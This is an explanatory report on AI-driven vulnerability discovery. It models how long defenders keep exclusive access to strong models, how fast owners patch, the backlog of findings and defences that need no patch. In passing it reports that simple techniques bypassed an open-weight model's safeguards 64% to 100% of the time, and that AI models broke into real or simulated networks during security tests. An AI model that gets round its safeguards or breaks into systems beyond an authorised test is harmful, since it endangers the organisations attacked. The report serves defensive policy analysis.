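### What could end a window early

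All these lags apply only if attackers have to wait for someone to publish a model. If thieves copied a developer's model, the defenders' head start would end that day. Raschka also notes that laboratories may reach a given score with private models before they release anything, so hackers working for a government might not have to wait for a public release either.

Distillation is a slower way to copy a model, in which a developer trains a new model on a stronger one's output. Some researchers suspect that Zhipu made GLM-5.2 this way from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to a summary of Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. If they are right, that would help explain how GLM-5.2 caught up so fast. Restricting a model to selected partners should make distillation harder, because it requires a great many of the model's answers.

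A rival can also release an equally good model. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive in June, and it beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI makes organisations register before using its strongest hacking models, so the release probably helped defenders more than attackers.

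GLM-5.3 had no such restriction once its weights were released. Fasano and colleagues bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that never worked on Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so an outside test would be more convincing.

Open-weight developers can choose to lengthen the window a little. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety testing. Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), though given AISI's result, the cut can't have weakened the model very much.

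Attackers may also take time to use a new model widely. Poireault reports that Moody's sees high computing costs as one barrier to large autonomous attacks, though a temporary one. Costs are already falling. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2.

### The model

Suppose the window lasts W days, the maker releases a fix on day a, and owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every h days. Owners have W − a days to install the fix before the window closes. After h days half the systems are still vulnerable, after 2h days a quarter, and so on. The share protected by the end is therefore:

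1 − 2^(−(W − a)/h)

If the fix comes out on day W or later, the share is zero.

A reasonable value for h is 87 days, Moody's median time to patch for exploited flaws visible from the internet. If the window is four months and the fix comes out on day 14, owners have 106 days to install it, or 1.22 times h. The share of systems still vulnerable when the window closes is 2^(−1.22), or 43%, so 57% have the fix.

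| Length of window | Fix on day 14 | Fix on day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (90 days) | 45% | 0% |
| 4 months (120 days) | 57% | 21% |
| 7 months (210 days) | 79% | 62% |

A fix on day 14 is close to the best case, because someone has to find the flaw almost immediately and the maker has to patch it within two weeks, the average Anthropic gave for serious flaws. Even then, more than two in five systems are still open to attack at the end of a four-month window, and about one in five at the end of a seven-month window.

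A fix might arrive on day 90 because defenders found the flaw on the first day and the maker used the whole customary disclosure period, or because they found it on day 76 and the maker took two weeks. In a four-month window, owners then have only a month to install it, and about a fifth of systems get the fix in time. A seven-month window raises the share to 62%, slightly more than a quick fix achieves in four months.

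In practice defenders find flaws throughout the window, and those found late lower the average share protected. If makers released fixes at an even rate from the first day to the last, that average would be 36% for a four-month window and 51% for a seven-month one.

### Slower patching, and owners who never patch

The 87-day median is for flaws that attackers were already using. When only defenders know about a flaw, owners have less reason to hurry, so the median of 107 days that Moody's found for other flaws is probably a better match. With h = 107 and a fix on day 14, the share protected is 50% after four months and 72% after seven. With a fix on day 90, the shares are 18% and 54%.

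The formula also assumes that every owner patches eventually, but some never do. In Qualys' data on company networks, owners had closed half of the 2025 instances by about day 17 after CISA listed the flaw. With h = 17, the formula predicts that 2% would still be open on day 91, but the real share was 21% because patching starts quickly and then slows down.

This matters less here than it might seem, because the 87-day median already counts unpatched machines. Suppose a fifth of systems never get the fix. To keep the overall median at 87 days, the owners of the other four-fifths must patch half of what remains every 61 days. The results then become:

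| Length of window | Fix on day 14 | Fix on day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 56% instead of 57% | 23% instead of 21% |
| 7 months | 71% instead of 79% | 59% instead of 62% |

Accounting for owners who never patch barely changes the estimate at four months but changes it noticeably at seven. A year after the fix, about 95% of systems are protected under the original formula and 79% under the adjusted one. Each extra month in the window therefore adds less protection than the month before, and the gains shrink sooner than the original formula implies.

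### Phones

The formula doesn't fit Google's Pixel phones. Linux fixes took a median of 181 days to reach Pixel firmware, so fewer than half would arrive within a 120-day window even if Linux developers published them on its first day.

Putting h = 181 into the formula gives 37% after 120 days, which is probably too high. Owners can't install a fix until Google ships it, so the share protected stays at zero for months and then rises quickly. The formula predicts that a fifth of fixes arrive within 60 days, but none arrived that early in the eight measured cases.

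Even a new update can leave publicly known flaws unfixed. Shehada and Qian found that, on the day of release, 64.1% of the Pixel firmware images they checked contained at least one flaw from their study whose CVE was already public.

### Attacks before the window closes

Unpatched systems may be unsafe before day W, because once a fix is public, attackers with a weaker model can use the fix to develop an exploit. The calculation so far does not include this risk.

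Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, using GLM-5.3 and security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model built working one-click exploits for six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has over 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A fix that hasn't shipped protects no ordinary users, even those who install every update promptly.

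If attackers first use a flaw t days after its fix comes out, the share of systems protected by then is 1 − 2^(−t/h). With h = 87 days, owners have patched 5% of systems after a week and 21% after a month. Another three months of exclusive access would change neither figure, because the formula doesn't depend on the length of the window.

This is the worst case for a single flaw. Attackers never exploit most patched flaws. The formula with W applies to flaws that attackers ignore until they have a model as strong as the defenders', and the formula with t applies to flaws they learn about from the patch. Nobody knows in advance which group a flaw will be in.

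### The backlog of findings

These percentages apply only to flaws that have been reported and fixed, and most of Project Glasswing's open-source findings had not been. In early September, after about 150 days, Anthropic's ledger held 2,736 of the 26,153 findings, or about 18 a day. At that rate, the remaining 23,400 would take another 1,280 days, about three and a half years. About 2,200 findings would enter the ledger in a four-month window, and 3,800 in a seven-month window.

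Some of the backlog doesn't need fixing. Garrity points out that a finding may be an ordinary bug, or may be in code that no attacker can reach. When Mythos Preview produced five findings in curl, the maintainers accepted one as a vulnerability and one as an ordinary bug, and rejected three as false alarms.

But a false finding saves time only if someone can dismiss it quickly. Reviewing the most severe findings first, as Anthropic does, helps more. In May, the model had rated 27% of its candidates high or critical. If the same share of the September backlog was that severe, reviewers handling 18 a day could finish those findings in just under a year.

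Anthropic has also clearly been getting through findings faster than before, even allowing for duplicate and withdrawn entries. The ledger gained about 4,600 entries in the two months to 2 November, or roughly 75 a day, which would clear the September backlog in ten months. That overstates the progress, because the number of entries marked as duplicate or withdrawn rose by about 1,800 over the same period.

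Anthropic's models added new candidates even faster, about 11,800 in those two months, or nearly 200 a day. The number outside the ledger grew from 23,400 to 30,600, so at these rates the backlog would never clear.

Other developers' models are adding to the work. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some of these may duplicate Anthropic's findings, but a maintainer has to read both reports to find out.

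### Which change helps most

In the formula, W and a appear only as W − a, so a fix that comes a day sooner has the same effect as a window that lasts a day longer. Patching twice as fast has the same effect as doubling the time owners have. The table shows what each change would do in a four-month window with h = 87.

| Change | Fix on day 90 | Fix on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 57% |
| Window lasts 30 days longer | 38% | 66% |
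| Fix comes 30 days sooner | 38% | 62%, if it comes on day 0 |
| Owners patch twice as fast | 38% | 82% |

The three changes help equally when the fix is slow, but faster installation helps far more when the fix is quick. In that case, the window would have to grow from 120 days to 226 to match it. Faster installation is also the only one of the three that helps against attackers who work from the patch, raising the share protected a month after the fix from 21% to 38%.

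The order is different for Project Glasswing's open-source flaws because few of them had a fix. By 2 November, day 209, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them. They released those patches at a fairly steady pace, so with h = 87 owners would have installed about half of them. Counting every flaw equally, that would protect about 6% of the vulnerable systems.

The figure would have been 12% if every owner had installed each patch on the day it came out, and 51% if owners had been no faster but maintainers had patched all the reported flaws at the same steady pace. For projects that depend on volunteers, paying people to check reports and write fixes would therefore help much more than hurrying users. A company that already fixes its own code within weeks would gain more by getting its customers to install the updates.

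Defenders have the least control over the length of the window. Anthropic can decide when to release its own models, but the window also closes when Zhipu, Moonshot or another developer releases a model that is good enough.

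## What patching times leave out as a measure of hardening

A calculation based on patching times treats a system as endangered until its owner installs the fix and as safe afterward. This can overstate the safety of patched systems. It can also overstate the danger to unpatched ones, because attackers never use most flaws and owners can often block an attack without a patch.

### Attackers use only a few flaws

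In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 1.4 flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities for every 100 new CVEs, down from a peak of 2.7 in late 2023. If attackers ignore more than 98 flaws in 100, most delays in patching don't make anyone less safe.

The ratio of 1.4 listings per 100 new CVEs compares listings of flaws of any age with the CVEs published in the same six months, so it is not the chance that attackers will use a given new flaw. With 495 listings, the ratio implies about 35,000 new CVEs. Attackers used about 200 of those, or 0.6%, within 31 days. They will use more later, since attacks often begin months or years after publication, but VulnCheck considers it too early to say how many.

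VulnCheck also examined 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, which VulnCheck considers close to the general rate of 1.4%. The comparison is loose because only the 1.3% is based on a fixed group of flaws. If most of the AI-found flaws were recent, the 0.6% rate may be a better comparison, and attackers would have used AI-found flaws about twice as often. Even that difference could just reflect which software people search with AI tools. The 14 include flaws in Windows and Linux, which attract attackers no matter who finds the flaws.

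Even if attackers exploit only a small share of all flaws, an organisation with many unpatched flaws probably has at least one that they will exploit. Suppose a company has 200 unpatched flaws, and each has an independent 1.4% chance of eventually being used by attackers somewhere in the world. The chance that attackers use at least one is 1 − 0.986^200, or 94%. With 20 unpatched flaws, it is 25%. Attackers may never target this company, but it can't tell in advance which of its flaws they will use.

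The rate may also rise. Chauvin writes in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that about 4,000 flaws received a "critical" rating in 2025, while CISA added only about 240 to its list, a ratio of 17 to 1. Chauvin attributes most of this gap to attackers' lack of time and expects AI to close it by making exploits easy to produce. The ratio depends heavily on the list, though, and falls to less than 5 to 1 with the 884 flaws that VulnCheck listed that year. Some critical flaws are also in programs that hardly anyone runs, and attackers will have little use for those even when exploits take no effort to produce.

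So far, the large number of newly found flaws has not brought a matching rise in exploitation. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that Linux developers had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month, but that experts had seen no such rise. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, all of which used familiar kinds of weakness. AI seems to have increased the number of attacks without yet widening the range of flaws that attackers use.

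### Would attackers have found the same flaw?

When defenders find and fix a flaw that nobody else knows about, they prevent an attack only if attackers would have found it too. Researchers call a second, independent discovery a rediscovery or collision, and in 2017 two groups published quite different estimates of how often it happens.

RAND, a US think tank, used data from 2002 to 2016 to study zero-day exploits that one group had kept secret. According to CyberScoop, others had discovered 0.87% of the flaws after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years. On these figures, finding and fixing a flaw usually protects users from an attack that was years away.

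*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rates of rediscovery. According to Naked Security, its first version covered more than 4,300 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and put rediscovery at 15% to 20% within a year. A revision three months later lowered this to 12.7% overall, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android.

Part of the difference comes from what each group could see. RAND measured how often a secret flaw became public, so it would miss cases where a rival found the same flaw and also kept it secret. Lawfare adds that RAND's collection was small and possibly unusual. Herr and colleagues studied popular software, where two people are more likely to find the same flaw because many are looking.

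For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. If that share holds for Chrome alone, someone else found at least 6.5% of its flaws within a month, more than RAND's figure for a whole year. To interpret a rediscovery rate, one therefore needs to know what period and kind of software it covers.

*Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Ablon, Herr and colleagues, 2017), a joint presentation of RAND and Harvard research, gives two possible reasons for a low rate of bug collisions (independent discoveries of the same flaw). Flaws may be so plentiful that two searchers rarely pick the same one, in which case fixing one does little because attackers will find another. The other possibility is that flaws are so hard to find that few people ever find the same one.

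AI could change both conditions. Chauvin describes human searching as "sparse sampling", in which attackers and defenders each examine a small part of the code and rarely overlap. A model can read far more of the code. Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier tools, found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed.

A hypothetical program with 1,000 flaws shows why the overlap matters. The table assumes that every user installs a fix for each flaw the defenders find.

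| What each side finds | Flaws attackers find | Defenders found them too | Left for attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% each, independently | 50 | 2 or 3 | About 47 |
| 75% each, independently | 750 | 562 | 188 |
| 75% each, with 90% in common | 750 | 675 | 75 |
| The same 75% | 750 | 750 | 0 |

If both sides get much better but search independently, attackers end up with four times as many usable flaws as before, even though defenders have fixed three-quarters of the total. Defenders gain most when the two sides find the same flaws. Chauvin expects a large overlap when both use the same model on the same code, and similar models trained on similar data may behave much the same way.

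Attackers can try to reduce the overlap. According to Chauvin, they already concentrate on code that they know nobody has fuzzed, meaning tested automatically with huge numbers of inputs to see what breaks it. With AI, they could pick projects that Anthropic and other defenders haven't scanned.

There doesn't seem to be an estimate of rediscovery by AI models like the estimates from 2017. Google's Project Zero and Anthropic both shortened their disclosure deadlines because they expect more rediscovery, and outsiders had already fixed some of Project Glasswing's findings. The old rates are therefore probably too low for attackers with strong models. If the old rates still held, publishing fixes in bulk would leave slow patchers worse off. At RAND's yearly rate, 57 of 1,000 secret flaws would have come out within a year anyway, but publishing fixes for all 1,000 would reveal the other 943 too.

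### Defences that need no patch

Some hardening never appears in patching data. In *The Defender’s Window*, Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes asking ChatGPT to check the security of a simple personal website. In about 15 minutes it found 13 problems. For example, the site's settings let attackers forge emails from Brockman's address, and some of its traffic was unencrypted. ChatGPT fixed the problems in about an hour, mostly by changing settings, and removed an insecure software library. A company network is much harder to change, and Brockman thinks many of the 13 problems were harmless on their own.

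The main defences of this kind each cover a different part of an attack:

| Defence | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a machine off the internet | Direct attacks from outside, even through unknown flaws | An intruder already inside the network |
| Multi-factor login, which asks for more than a password | Most uses of a stolen password | A flaw that bypasses the login |
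| Separating parts of a network | An intruder's spread from one machine to the rest | The first break-in |
| Filtering traffic | Attacks that the filter recognises | New or disguised attacks |

Exploited flaws accounted for only 31% of the known entry points in Verizon's study of break-ins, so passwords matter too. AI attackers also use stolen logins. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. In most cases they got in by basic means such as reusing exposed login details, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

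The strongest evidence for these defences is the NCSC's November judgement that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software made for authorised security tests, often with cheap open models. They worked fast and tried everything, which made them easy to detect.

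This is an expert judgement without published counts. Good practice includes prompt patching, so the result can't be credited entirely to the other defences. The judgement also covers only the attacks the NCSC heard about, and quieter ones may have succeeded unnoticed.

A week later, the NCSC sounded more worried. AISI had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which followed many good practices and had no deliberately planted way in. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) describes the results. With safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all twelve runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

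The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No security team was watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The NCSC warns against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

The two NCSC statements are compatible because they concern different attackers. In the autumn, criminals had cheap open models, while AISI tested some of the strongest models. The NCSC expects open models to reach a comparable level during 2027, so its November judgement may not hold for long.

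Its advice after the test was to take machines off the internet wherever possible, replace or remove old systems that nobody can patch or monitor, and patch the remaining exposed machines within hours. Other defences therefore leave fewer machines that need a fast patch, but patching time matters more than before for those machines.

Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security firm Symantec, wants organisations to measure their average time to mitigate instead of their time to patch, as Coker (2026) reports in *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*. O'Brien supports this with the Zero Day Clock's averages, which exaggerate how much faster attackers have become. The advice makes sense without those averages, because even before anyone has found a flaw, a company can limit which programs may run and what each account may do.

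Time to mitigate would also capture delays that patching data miss. When AI agents attacked the Dutch volunteer group DIVD in September 2026, the group took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to begin responding and another nine hours to contain it. No regular series of such figures covers many organisations. In a rare measured case, the French supermarkets took most of their exposed refrigeration controllers off the internet in three days, but they had just suffered a major attack.

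### Software that its maker updates

Company patching medians are also of little use for judging software that the maker updates directly. Google's Chrome 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). A user gets hundreds of these fixes by restarting the browser once. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how the Chrome team uses AI to find, sort and patch such bugs.

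Chromium's *Chrome Security Update FAQ* advises users to give all security fixes equal priority and update automatically, so they don't have to decide which to install first. A company with a thousand separate patches for its servers can't follow that advice, which is why CISA's directive sorts flaws by urgency.

Google has also shortened the wait for a release. Around 2020, public fixes took an average of 35 days to be released in Chrome, according to TweakTown's *Google gets serious about making its Chrome browser more secure*. Google later moved to weekly security updates and is now trying two a week. If fixes become ready at random times, going from one update a week to two cuts the average wait for the next release from 3.5 days to less than two.

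Automatic updates greatly change the patching formula's results. Half of the exposed company systems that are still unpatched get patched every 87 days. Suppose that for browsers the interval is 5 days, which is an invented figure. If a fix is released on day 90 of a four-month window, 62% of browsers are protected a week later, compared with 5% of the company systems. By the end of the window, the shares are 98% and 21%.

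Even with two releases a week, some delay remains. As with Firefox, attackers can read a fix before users receive it. Android Authority also notes that people put off restarting their browsers, and someone who doesn't restart for a month gets none of the fixes released in that time.

Cloud providers can patch even faster because customers have nothing to install. A company that moves its email to a cloud service removes a server from its patching data, but its slowest equipment stays in, so its median patching time could rise even though the company is safer. Customers can still choose weak settings. Brockman's website ran on two large cloud services, and the unencrypted traffic passed between them.

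Central updates can also spread a mistake. A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world in 2024. Refrigeration controllers, old routers and many medical devices often have no central service to send them updates.

### Four readings of the evidence

Chauvin is optimistic about the long run, arguing that most severe flaws are easy to spot for anyone who reads the right piece of code, but that nobody had read most of the code until models could. Chauvin expects no later model to find as many old flaws as Mythos Preview, because it has already found so many of the easy ones. Developers can also use models to check new code before release, so that users never have to patch the flaws caught at that stage.

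Many users will be vulnerable in 2026 and 2027 because attackers will see published fixes before those users install them. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the US think tank CSIS, also expects a period of severe vulnerability before AI defences are fully in place.

The weakest part of Chauvin's case is the guess that models have already found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws. After Mythos Preview had searched curl's code, a scan with Anthropic's tools found one of the worst flaws in years. This is only one project, but it suggests that a single search may miss something serious.

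Ee and Kraprayoon focus on the organisations that patch late. They compare restricted access to a lockdown, which gains time but doesn't cure the disease. China kept Covid-19 out for two years but vaccinated too few elderly people, and a deadly wave followed when the restrictions ended. Cyber defenders could likewise be no better prepared when their head start ends.

The plan begins with choosing whom to help first. It could start by strengthening either cloud and security companies that already protect many customers, or water, power and other services whose failure would do the most harm. The chosen organisations would need tools for patching and tracking equipment as well as for finding flaws. A US health research agency is already spending more than $40 million on such tools for hospitals, with simulated hospitals to test them in.

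The patching data support this diagnosis, since the slowest organisations often didn't install available fixes. It is less clear that the remedy can be carried out in five to seven months. Ee and Kraprayoon themselves write that a hospital can't build the knowledge to supervise a new tool overnight.

Brockman wants security teams to give an AI agent access to their most important systems now, and to have it work through the backlog of known flaws and draft fixes for people to review. The essay followed an incident in which OpenAI's models, during a security test, used previously unknown flaws and leaked login details to break into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brockman argues that ordinary attackers will soon be able to do the same, because open-weight models are only months behind.

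OpenAI's *Defense Factory* adds that defenders have two built-in advantages. They can show the model their own source code, and they can use the best models before attackers have anything similar. Having the source code would still be an advantage after exclusive access to the models ends, though not for open-source software.

OpenAI sells the tools that Brockman recommends, although the essay also tells readers to consider competitors. Dave Chismon of the NCSC doubts that defenders can move so fast. Martin reports that Chismon argues attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. An attacker loses little when an agent makes a mistake, but the same mistake in a hospital's network could shut down a ward. CSIS notes that the best results for AI defence still come from controlled tests and pilot projects.

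VulnCheck calls the effects so far "real but modest". It bases this on counts of actual attacks, such as the steady number of new flaws attacked within a month, while the other three rely more on forecasts. VulnCheck also thinks that giving defenders strong models helps them more than it helps attackers.

VulnCheck's figures stop before the release of GLM-5.3 and the PaperCut campaign. The company also sells data that help customers pick out the few flaws that matter, so it has a commercial interest in the view that most flaws don't matter.

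These positions conflict less than they seem to, because VulnCheck describes the first half of 2026 and the others mostly describe what comes next. They do depend on different answers to three factual questions:

| Question | Answers | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| How many severe flaws remain after a strong model has searched a program? | Chauvin: about 20% to 30% | Later models' results on the same code |
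| Will attackers use a larger share of known flaws? | Chauvin: yes, as exploits get cheaper. VulnCheck: too early to tell | Attacks on CVEs from 2026, compared with older CVEs at the same age |
| Can most organisations use AI defences without outside help? | Brockman: they can start now. Ee and Kraprayoon: many hospitals, utilities and ports can't | Patching and mitigation times before and after such organisations get the tools |

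The second question will take longest to answer, because attackers may not use some of the flaws published in 2026 until years from now.
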